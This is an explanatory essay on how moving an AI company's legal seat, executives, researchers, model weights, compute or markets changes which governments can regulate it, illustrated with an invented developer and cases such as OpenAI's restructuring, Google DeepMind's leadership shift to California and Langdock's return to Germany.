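# Corporate relocation of AI leadership and the reach of national regulators

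## What can an AI company move, and what gives a government power over it?

Corporate relocation in the AI industry means moving an AI company's legal seat, executives, laboratories, data centers or market from one country to another. If a company has its seat in a country, employs people there, runs data centers there or sells to customers there, that country's government can usually regulate at least some of what it does. Lawyers call each of these connections a jurisdictional hook. Relocation can change a government's power over the company by adding or removing hooks.

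Cases in 2025 and 2026 drew attention to this question, including Google's shift of AI leadership from London to California and the sale of the start-up Manus to Meta, which was later unwound. The question matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a few countries are home to one, but many more want a say in what these companies do. Some companies relocate to come under lighter rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Others move for investors, staff or tax, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason applied. Whatever the reason, the regulator they leave may lose the same legal basis for its power over them.

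### Seven things that move separately

An AI developer has at least seven parts that can be in different countries: the legal seat, the people who make decisions, the researchers, the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the compute (the specialized chips and data centers that train and run the model), capital, and customers. There are few hard figures on how fast each can move, but the differences are large.

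A company's legal seat exists on paper, and moving it takes lawyers and money. Langdock, a German start-up that sells companies access to AI models, moved its seat in 2026. In June, it was revealed that an American parent, Langdock Inc., owned the whole business. *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?* (Steiger, 2026) reports that a new German holding company had taken over all the shares by September. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) called the move "highly unusual". Very little else moved. The same German subsidiary still ran the service, mainly on American computing and AI infrastructure, and the company still named two American firms as its most important venture investors. Company registers record a change of seat, but they may not show everything a regulator wants to know. Steiger could not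 establish who ultimately owned and controlled the new structure. Langdock is not a frontier developer, so its case is evidence of little beyond the mechanics of such a move.

Executives can relocate in weeks. Decision-making authority can move even faster, because a company can change who reports to whom without relocating anyone, and no public register records the change. Researchers take longer to move because they have families and visas to consider, and a company that closes a laboratory may lose half of them to competitors in the process. Their movements are also easier to track, through office leases and job advertisements. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking record amounts of office space in London. Both kept their parent companies in the United States. A country can therefore attract many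 researchers without the parent company moving there.

Model weights are files. A developer can train a model in one country and "trivially" move it to others, even where the laws on training or using it differ (*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, 2025). Copying the weights leaves the original in place and can happen without anyone outside the company noticing.

Data centers, at the other extreme, are not moved abroad. A developer that wants compute in another country has to build there, which requires permits and power and usually takes years, or rent, which can be quick if someone has spare chips. Data centers are also hard to hide. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) cataloged 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States from public sources alone, though they warn that some governments deliberately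 underreport theirs. It is much harder to tell from outside what a data center is computing on a given day.

A company can move capital across borders in days, and how much the public learns about it depends on disclosure rules. It cannot take its customers along, but it can close their accounts in a country overnight, and everyone affected will notice. It then loses the revenue from that market, so the threat to leave carries more weight against a small market than a large one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, names the country's relatively limited market size as a reason it could be open to "regulatory flight".

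### An invented developer

Real companies mix these parts in ways that make it hard to see which one matters, so an invented company, Pellam, is a clearer example. Pellam is a frontier developer with its legal seat in country A. Its chief executive and board work in country B, it trains its models in a data center in country C, and most of its paying customers live in country D.

For most real developers, A and B are the same place, the home country, where the parent company is both incorporated and run. A host country, such as C, is one where a developer has staff, laboratories or data centers but not its parent company. D is only a market.

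### The grounds for making a rule

All four governments may want to regulate Pellam, but whether they may do so depends partly on international law, which divides a state's power into several separate powers. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, distinguishes the authority to lay down legal norms, the authority to decide disputes and the authority to ensure compliance. The first is rule-making power, which lawyers call prescriptive jurisdiction, and the last is enforcement power. These two matter more to a company than the courts' power to decide disputes.

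A state needs a sufficient connection to whatever it wants to make rules about, and the most obvious connection is territory. The Restatement is an influential summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, a body of US lawyers. Its fourth edition, as reproduced on the open casebook site H2O, recognizes a state's power to make law for "persons, property, and conduct within its territory". B can therefore make rules for Pellam's executives and the decisions they make in their offices, C for the data center and the training done there, and D for the sales.

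Nationality is the ground that favors A. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, and Kamminga counts companies as nationals. The principle is older than the modern state system, and few dispute it. It lets A make rules for Pellam's conduct in B, C and D, even if Pellam has only a registered address in A. The United States and China already apply the principle to data. Richardson and colleagues note that both have laws compelling their companies to hand over data stored anywhere in the world.

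Effects felt at home can also give a government power over a company. In 1945 a US federal court, ruling on an aluminum cartel, held that a state may impose liability on foreigners for conduct abroad that has consequences within its borders. European governments disliked the idea for decades before adopting it themselves. Kamminga cites competition cases that Germany, France and the EU brought against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. This ground is the most useful one for D, and for a fifth country where Pellam has no office, server or customer.

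This principle may not suit AI well. Courts have mostly dealt with commercial harms such as rigged prices, and states disagree on exactly what the principle covers. Suppose Pellam trains a dangerous model and uses it only inside the company (internal deployment). People in D may be at risk, but nothing has happened to them yet. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, from 1987, covered conduct that has "or is intended to have" a substantial effect. The corresponding rule in the fourth edition mentions only conduct that has such an effect. Neither wording clearly covers harm that nobody intended and that has not yet happened.

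A government worried about such a risk might turn instead to the protective principle, which allows a state to act against threats from abroad to its essential interests. The standard examples are coups, terrorism and forged passports or currency. Nobody disputes that the principle exists, but Kamminga considers it a "rather uncertain basis" because its conditions are poorly defined. He lists two further grounds that belong mainly to criminal law: injury to a state's own nationals, and universal jurisdiction over crimes such as genocide.

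So A, B, C and D can all have a valid claim to make rules for Pellam, and there is no settled order of priority among those claims. Kamminga says states "pick and choose" among the principles to suit their policies. The same court can also reach different results on different subjects. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU could apply its emissions trading scheme to American airlines. In 2019 it held that the "right to be forgotten" did not oblige search engines outside the EU to remove links.

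A state's power to regulate has outer limits, but they are loosely defined. The Restatement's fourth edition requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, regrets that its drafters did not define the phrase further, and asks whether a payment between foreigners has a genuine connection to the United States merely because it clears in dollars through an American bank account. It is similarly unclear whether one rented server in a country, or a few dozen subscribers there, would connect an AI company to that country closely enough. The 1987 edition went further, saying that international law forbids a state to make rules where doing so would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The fourth edition's drafters found too little state practice to support this and kept reasonableness only as a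 guide for US courts interpreting US statutes. Ryngaert agrees with them about the practice but thinks that general principles of law, such as non-intervention and proportionality, may still impose a similar limit.

### Why enforcement stops at the border

A state's power to make rules can reach far beyond its borders, but its power to enforce them mostly cannot. Lawyers derive both points from the case of the *Lotus*, a French steamer that collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted a French national over the collision, France objected, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey on its president's casting vote. The judgment left states wide discretion to apply their laws to events abroad, but it also held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory without a rule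 permitting it. The French ship had sailed on to Istanbul, according to a 2006 survey by the secretariat of the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, so Turkey did not need to act on foreign territory.

Enforcement abroad without the host state's consent is still "absolutely unlawful", in Kamminga's words. To inspect the data center in C, D's inspectors need C's permission. If D fines Pellam, it can collect from Pellam's bank accounts and revenue in D, but it depends on foreign governments and courts to collect the rest. Some states have agreed in advance to enforce each other's judgments, as EU members did in a regulation of 2000, but that regulation covered civil and commercial cases, which normally don't include a regulator's fines.

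States can also resist foreign rules they think go too far. In 1982 the United States barred non-American firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it set penalties for foreign firms that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. Other governments protested and passed blocking statutes, which prohibit their own companies from complying. The United States eventually suspended enforcement of both measures.

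International lawyers describe rule-making that extends far beyond a state's borders. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, describes a domestic regulator as having direct authority inside its territory and none outside it, with foreign providers bound only if they sell or operate there. These accounts appear to disagree because the lawyers are describing the authority a state may lawfully claim, while the survey is closer to describing what a regulator can expect to enforce.

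A company's nationality gives its home government some power over its data centers abroad. If an American company runs C's data center, the US government can give orders to the company's headquarters without sending anyone to C. Richardson and colleagues estimate that US companies operate 48% of the non-US projects in their sample, measured by investment. They caution that a legal claim over a data center does not amount to control of it, because several governments may claim the same one, and the outcome then depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any existing agreements.

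### Applying a rule, finding out, compelling

When a government says it wants to "regulate" Pellam, it may want any of three things, and a relocation can deprive it of one without affecting the others.

A government may want a rule to apply to an AI company. D can require by law that every model sold there pass certain tests, and Pellam may obey simply because it wants the customers.

D may want to find out what Pellam is doing. If it uses compulsion, that is enforcement, and Kamminga counts police investigations, serving court papers and compulsory disclosure of documents among the acts that need the host state's agreement when done abroad. But governments also learn a good deal without compulsion, from what companies publish, what they agree to show and what their employees say.

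A government may also want to make Pellam do something or stop doing something. *Beyond Training* lists orders that a domestic regulator could already give using existing products, including licensing each deployment, limiting how fast customers can query a model, checking customers' identities and switching a model off. None of these orders reaches a foreign provider that does not sell in the country.

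A regulator can give orders that have legal force, and a company that ignores them can face penalties. A safety institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without any power to give orders. Writers on AI policy often group the two together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for example, puts AISI's voluntary evaluations in the same category as the EU AI Act, under "domestic frontier AI regulation". But the two are very different for a company thinking of moving. The Act binds developers within its reach whether or not they agree to it. The institute depends on pre-release access, meaning a developer's permission to test a model before its public release, which the developer can give or refuse wherever it is based.

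### Four moves

Suppose now that Pellam changes one thing at a time and leaves everything else as it was.

1. It moves its legal seat from A to a country with lighter rules.
2. Its chief executive and board leave B for another country, while the researchers who work for them stay.
3. It stops training in C and trains its next model in a data center somewhere else.
4. It withdraws from D and closes every account there, though what its models do elsewhere may still affect people in D.

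After each move, which governments can still apply a rule to Pellam, which can find out what it is doing, and which can make it stop?

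## Does it matter where the company is incorporated?

If Pellam moves only its legal seat out of country A, A can no longer treat it as a national. B, C and D keep their powers over it because its executives, data center and customers have not moved. A can no longer apply the laws that covered Pellam because it was incorporated there. There are not many of these laws, but a few are powerful.

### What company law decides

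US courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, meaning the relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. That law determines to whom directors owe duties, which shares carry votes, who can remove a director and which deals need shareholder approval. Many large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware.

Where a developer is incorporated affects who inside it can refuse to release a profitable model. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who hold a model back should be able to defend the decision as good for shareholders in the long run. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose written into the charter. Their directors have more freedom to withhold a model, although the legal form doesn't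 require them to use it.

Company law has little to do with what a developer sells. If Pellam's model injures someone in D, D's product liability law can apply wherever Pellam is incorporated. EU data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The EU AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market (makes it available there for the first time), including providers established elsewhere. American states' AI safety laws also do not depend on where a developer is incorporated.

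The place of incorporation can affect how a company is taxed. A company incorporated in the United States is American for federal tax purposes even if its managers all live abroad. EU–INC, the campaign for a single European company form, argues in *Europe’s Startup Moment* that taxes follow where a company operates and is administered, and that employment law follows the workers. The campaign wants founders to choose their place of registration freely, so it has a reason to play down the consequences. It is broadly right about employment, but its account of tax does not fit the US rule.

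Stock market rules also depend partly on where a company is incorporated. Orrick's *U.S. Listings For German Scale-ups* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes how a German company can list in Frankfurt and attract American investors while remaining legally European and avoiding the full burden of the rules for US issuers. A company incorporated abroad can still lose this lighter treatment if US residents hold most of the votes and, for example, its managers run it mainly from the United States.

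### How Delaware and California gained a say over OpenAI

OpenAI started as a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California and later built a for-profit business under the nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners, and its assets must serve its charitable purpose. If the directors let those assets go for less than they are worth, no shareholder can sue them, so state attorneys general do it on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general could claim that role at OpenAI because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and California's could because the nonprofit operated there.

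OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A charity would have given up control of an extremely valuable company, and Delaware and California wanted to know what it would get in return. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported in January that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had asked how OpenAI planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit. In April a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect those assets.

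In early May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Later that month, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". A footnote addressed a dispute over Bonta's authority and whether California or Delaware law applied to the internal affairs of a Delaware corporation. The question was serious, but Bonta and OpenAI settled before any court had to answer it.

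The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement dated October 27, describes a new public benefit corporation with the nonprofit "retaining control". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, more than a year after she began her review. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's summary, *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, she had checked that profit would not dilute the safety mission, that the nonprofit would keep control and that the deal would treat it fairly.

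The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported several terms that Jennings obtained. The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can review how OpenAI develops its technology and can stop a product's release. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about 26% of the company, a stake valued at $130 billion (KPBS, 2025). Microsoft owns slightly more. A shareholder with 26% normally cannot choose a whole board, but the foundation can because the restructuring gave it special rights over the board. A company's internal rules can give a shareholder more control than its stake alone would.

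When the restructuring deal closed, OpenAI also pledged to remain in California. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives discussed leaving the state as opposition to the restructuring grew, and the company said it had no plans to leave. About two weeks before the deal closed, chief executive Sam Altman told Bonta that OpenAI would continue and expand its operations in California, and this assurance helped the company win approval, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Journal report.

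Leaving California would probably not have ended Bonta's authority over OpenAI. A charity's assets stay committed to its purpose even if its staff move, and taking those assets out of the state would have given him something else to investigate. California would have lost jobs and tax revenue, so a departure would have hurt the state politically more than it weakened Bonta's legal position. The pledge did not concern where OpenAI was incorporated, which was Delaware throughout.

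Critics doubt that the two states obtained much. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The terms leave room for that worry, because if only two of the nonprofit's directors have to be independent of the company's board, the rest can sit on both boards and oversee their own decisions. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, also objected to the deal. His lawyer said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

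Two state officials secured a safety committee inside OpenAI that can stop a release, without any special AI law. This is the best evidence that the place of incorporation can matter for safety, but it doesn't generalize well. Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, were also Delaware corporations in 2025, but Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had no comparable way to demand a safety committee from either. She had leverage over OpenAI because a charity controlled it and the charity needed to change the arrangement. California had similar leverage even though OpenAI wasn't incorporated there.

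### Microsoft's emails in Ireland

The best-known test of a home government's power over data its companies hold abroad began on December 4, 2013, when US prosecutors obtained a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account. The emails were stored in a data center in Dublin, and the warrant covered information stored at premises that Microsoft "owned, maintained, controlled, or operated", according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *CLOUD Act Moots Microsoft Data Privacy Case Before U.S. Supreme Court* (2018).

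Microsoft refused to hand over the emails, arguing that a US warrant had no force in Ireland. The government answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve them from the United States. Both points were accurate, so the case depended on whether the search took place where the emails were stored, which would make it enforcement on foreign soil, or where an employee typed the command, which would make it an ordinary order to an American company. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the case went to the Supreme Court.

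Congress changed the law before the Court ruled. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires providers of communications or cloud services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if it is outside the United States. The Justice Department withdrew the old warrant, and both sides agreed that nothing was left to decide.

The CLOUD Act can apply to any provider over which US courts have jurisdiction, including some foreign ones, although Europeans often discuss it as a law about American companies. The provider must also control the data. Courts differ on the test for control, but a legal right or a practical ability to get the data can be enough, according to Inside Privacy (2019), a law firm's blog. A US subsidiary of an Irish parent might therefore have to produce the parent's data. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), a paper published at Georgetown,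 warns that uncertainty about the test could lead bolder investigators to demand more than the law allows and others to rely on slow treaty requests.

An American parent makes it much easier for a US prosecutor to obtain a company's data. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024), a European company that wanted to avoid the CLOUD Act completely could not have a US parent, because the parent would count as controlling the data. It would also have to avoid significant contacts with the United States, which in the firm's view rules out selling to customers there. Any other US affiliate would have to have no control over the data.

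*Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, a law review article, argues that where a provider is headquartered should not affect such requests, because treating foreign and American providers alike would discourage countries from walling off their parts of the internet. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Rubio lässt US-Diplomaten den CLOUD Act verteidigen* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed American diplomats in November 2026 to defend the CLOUD Act abroad.

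The CLOUD Act probably covers an AI company's stored chatbot conversations with customers, but it gives the government much less power over the model itself. Investigators use the act to collect evidence of crimes. It does not let a US regulator test a model in a foreign data center or stop a training run there.

Sanctions give the United States broader reach, because they generally bind companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. In 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and the Associated Press reported that his Microsoft email account had been suspended. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the court's access to its services had been affected, according to Fortune (2026). The facts remain disputed, so the episode is weak evidence that US sanctions cut off a foreign customer. But it may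 have contributed to the court's decision, announced a few months later, to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, which the German government backs.

### What Langdock bought for its millions

The German start-up Langdock moved its parent company home in 2026. In March 2025, its chief executive, Lennard Schmidt, had said that moving to the United States was "still on the table", and its executives were spending much of their time in New York and San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *German AI startup Langdock mulls US move* (2025). The European Investment Bank found that many young European companies move their holding company, legal headquarters or executives abroad, most often to the United States (EIB (2025)).

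Langdock's main reason for coming back was commercial. Euronews reported that it wants to become a "European hyperscaler", a cloud provider on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft. *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026) reports that it also plans to invest in its own data center. Langdock sells itself on compliance with European rules, which makes an American parent awkward. Steiger and Von Gunten discuss criticism of its American ownership in *DAT431 KI-Dienst Langdock*, a data protection podcast.

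Euronews put the cost in the millions. Tax may explain much of that, because the United States generally taxes a corporation that gives up a valuable subsidiary as if it had sold the subsidiary at market price. For a frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that tax could be enormous.

Such a developer might try to avoid the bill by putting a new foreign company on top of the American one, but Congress made that unattractive in 2004. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent, US tax law can still treat it as American unless the group does substantial business in the new country. Langdock had a real business in Berlin, but an American developer that took an address in Dublin and kept everyone in San Francisco would have no such business in Ireland.

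The new structure is German at every level that Steiger could trace. Two German trust companies hold at least some of the new holding company's shares on behalf of others. The three founders together hold more than 75% of the shares, directly or indirectly, but because of the trusts, someone else may be entitled to part of the value. Langdock says that founders and employees living in Europe own 80%.

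The move ended the simplest US claim on Langdock's data, which was through its American parent. The top company's place of incorporation also no longer obliges it to comply with US sanctions. However, the old parent survives as Langdock LLC. If it is still part of the group, it must have no access to customers' data under Greenberg Traurig's last condition. American venture investors are less of a problem as long as they hold minority stakes and have no access to the data.

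The US government could still obtain Langdock's data through its suppliers. Steiger and Von Gunten found Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI in the company's data processing contract, all with infrastructure in Europe. A US court could order Microsoft to produce data it holds for Langdock in a European data center, as prosecutors sought with the emails in Dublin. Encryption helps protect stored files, but a company that runs an AI model for someone else generally has to process the text in readable form. If Langdock sells to Americans, a US court might also claim jurisdiction over it directly.

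Langdock's planned data center could therefore do more for its independence than its new holding company has. But Langdock would need to run models there that it can host itself, and the strongest models belong to American companies that don't share the weights.

### Is a change of seat mostly paper?

There is a strong case that the place of incorporation matters little for AI rules. Most of the rules that a frontier developer might want to escape depend on what it sells, where it works or whom its products affect. Langdock changed its nationality without changing its service or its main suppliers. Governments can also disregard a company's new legal home when they care enough, as Congress did with tax. Chinese authorities intervened in Manus's sale to Meta even though Manus was incorporated in Singapore.

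Those who think incorporation matters can point to laws that use it as the test. Under US sanctions, a parent company that leaves the United States can stop being a "US person" even if it keeps selling the same product to the same customers. An American parent also counts as controlling its subsidiaries' data, so removing the parent has a legal effect even if the servers stay where they are.

Governments can also make a company's seat matter more by including it in their rules for buyers. The EU's draft certification scheme for cloud services, first released in December 2020, has three levels of assurance and requires providers to disclose where data is and which countries' laws apply to it. The European Commission then asked for an added "sovereignty" requirement at the highest level, according to EUISS (2025), the EU's foreign policy research institute. A 2024 draft left it out. If European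 buyers had to use a provider free of foreign control, the millions Langdock spent would look worthwhile, and an American company could not qualify by building another data center in Frankfurt.

A developer that wants to escape safety rules usually gains little by changing only where it is incorporated. For most frontier developers, A and B are the same country, so its government can still give orders to the executives who work there after the company reincorporates elsewhere. Pellam is unusual because its executives already work in another country. If its only connection with A is a registered address, A loses nearly all its power over Pellam when that address changes. A would keep more power if Pellam were owned by a charity in A, as OpenAI was in Delaware. A's attorney general could then demand conditions before the charity gave up control, and would have the most leverage while Pellam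 was trying to leave.

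## Does it matter where the executives and researchers work?

In Pellam's second move, the chief executive and board leave country B while the researchers stay. Google made a similar move, and in August 2026 it finished shifting control of its AI work from London to California. Britain was only ever a host country for Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is American. Google's legal seat, London laboratory and British customers did not move, so the case shows fairly clearly what a government loses when the decision-makers leave.

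### How Google's AI leadership left London

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for £400 million in 2014, and co-founder Demis Hassabis kept running it from there. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a laboratory at the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and Hassabis led the combined unit, Google DeepMind. ThePrint's *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, calls DeepMind an American takeover on the outside and a British one on the inside. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers still worked on two continents after the merger, which complicated decisions and frustrated people on both.

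The shift began more than a year before Google announced it. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a second job as Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to him (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View, in 2025 according to Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* and in 2026 according to The Straits Times. One of Cai's sources said that some London leaders then lost influence over the technical direction of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important AI coding project, also moved from Britain to California.

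On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president under Pichai, and nobody replaced Hassabis as chief executive. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions.

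At a meeting the next day, staff heard that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would join the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models.

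Hassabis still works in London, in a new office called Platform 37, and advises Kavukcuoglu and other leaders. In November Google announced a plan to buy another building nearby, 6 Pancras Square (Alessi, 2026, *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*). Google denies that power has shifted to Mountain View, and said that much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London and that the unit would keep its research autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). That is hard to reconcile with giving the final say to someone who works in California. A new building is good evidence that Google will employ people in London, but little evidence of what they will be allowed to decide.

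### Was Google avoiding regulation?

The explanations for the change are mostly commercial. Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate", and its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Cai's sources tied the reorganization to Google's effort to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Managers in Google's cloud division also expected Kavukcuoglu to ease their disputes with DeepMind over scarce AI chips.

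*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a more personal explanation. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had forced him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* puts more weight on power inside the company, saying that control returned to Silicon Valley and influence to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, thinks the rival accounts "do not quite agree". They are compatible, though, since Hassabis may have wanted to give up a job that headquarters wanted back.

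None of these accounts gives regulation as a motive, and Hassabis was asking for more of it. Three weeks before he stepped aside, he proposed an industry-funded body, answerable to the US government, to test the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Testing would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

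British labor law mattered to some of the staff. In May 2026, a group of DeepMind employees in London began campaigning for union recognition in response to Google's deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. Nolan reports that employees feared American leaders would be less accommodating. But Kavukcuoglu was promoted almost a year before the campaign began, so the union is unlikely to explain the move.

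The union's legal position depends on where its members work. If talks fail, it can ask a British tribunal, the Central Arbitration Committee, to order recognition, wherever Kavukcuoglu works. Moving the researchers abroad would affect the claim by shrinking the group the union wants to represent. Even if the claim succeeded, Google would normally have to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, not military contracts.

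### What Britain can still order Google to do

Britain's data protection law covers Google because the company has offices in Britain and offers services to people there. The regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2020 Google made its American company, Google LLC, responsible for British users' data, so the regulator was already dealing with a company in California while Hassabis ran DeepMind from London.

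The regulator's best-known case involving DeepMind did not depend on DeepMind's location either. In 2017 it found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. It acted against the trust, which was legally responsible for the records. The regulator could still act against a British hospital that sent records to Mountain View, because the change of leadership did not affect this power.

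In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to set rules for how Google treats users and other businesses. The fine for breaking them can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The designation is based on Google's market power and its connection to Britain, and having many British users is enough of a connection. It covers the AI-written answers in Google's search results. The authority left out the Gemini assistant but said it would keep that decision under review.

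The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search engines and services where users share content, if they have a significant number of British users or target the British market. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The act covers chatbots only partly, for example when they search the web. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Google's duties under the act are the same as before the move, although the move may affect which of its managers can face prosecution.

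Britain had no frontier AI statute that the move could weaken. In July 2024 the government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would have created an AI authority, but it lacked government backing. Fortune (2025) reported that AISI tested models from Google DeepMind and other developers under voluntary agreements.

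Kavukcuoglu's move won't matter if Parliament regulates only the models that companies offer to people in Britain, but it could matter if Parliament regulates how companies use models internally. While the person deciding how to train and use Gemini worked in London, Britain could regulate those decisions as conduct on its own territory. It can still regulate Google's research in King's Cross, but it now has a weaker claim over decisions made in Mountain View about models that British customers never use.

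### Arrest and questioning

A government normally can't arrest someone abroad, but it can wait for the person to visit. Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder and chief executive, ran the messaging service from Dubai. On August 24, 2024, French police arrested him when he landed at Le Bourget, near Paris. Four days later, investigating judges placed him under formal investigation for, among other things, complicity in running a platform that enabled illegal transactions and refusing to give the authorities information. They set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving France. A judge let him travel to Dubai in March 2025, and the restrictions ended that November.

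Telegram became more cooperative soon after Durov's arrest. In September 2024 it changed its terms to say it would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to a valid legal request. Telegram reported fulfilling 14 US requests for user data in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 in the whole year. Durov said little had changed, because Telegram had been able to disclose such data since 2018, and that European authorities had started sending requests to the right address. That may explain part of the increase, but the timing makes it hard to believe the arrest had no effect.

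Durov is also a French citizen, but France didn't need his citizenship to arrest him on its own soil. An executive who stays out of a country is much safer from arrest there. France had great leverage over Telegram while Durov was in the country, and might have had very little if he had flown somewhere else.

Employees below a company's top leadership can provide similar leverage. In September 2021 Russia wanted Google to remove an app that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team had made to coordinate votes against the ruling party. According to a 2022 Washington Post report, Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her that she would go to prison unless the app was gone within 24 hours. Google moved her to a hotel, where the agents found her again. It removed the app within hours. The threat worked because Google cared what happened to her. This is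 a good reason for caution about praising local staff as a way to hold companies to account, since a government can use them to enforce censorship as easily as safety rules.

A company can try to remove this leverage by removing its staff, as X did in Brazil. Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, had ordered X to block accounts that he said spread disinformation and attacks on democracy. On August 17, 2024, X said Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative, and it closed its Brazilian office while keeping the service available. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. When it didn't, on August 30 he ordered internet providers to block X nationwide. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk, and had about $3 million transferred from the two companies to the treasury.

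X gave in within weeks, blocking the accounts, appointing a representative and paying its fines. Moraes restored access on October 8. Closing the office had protected one employee from arrest, but X still had millions of Brazilian users to lose, and Musk had money in the country through another company. A developer with few customers in Brazil and no related business there could have held out longer.

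Governments also want to question people, and distance matters more for questioning than for fines. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Commons repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to testify about the misuse of users' data. He declined, and the committee could only warn that it would summon him formally the next time he entered the country. That November the committee learned that Ted Kramer was in London on business and had access to internal Facebook documents. Kramer had founded a small American software company that was suing Facebook. A parliamentary official escorted him to Parliament, where he was told that he risked a fine or imprisonment, and he handed over the documents.

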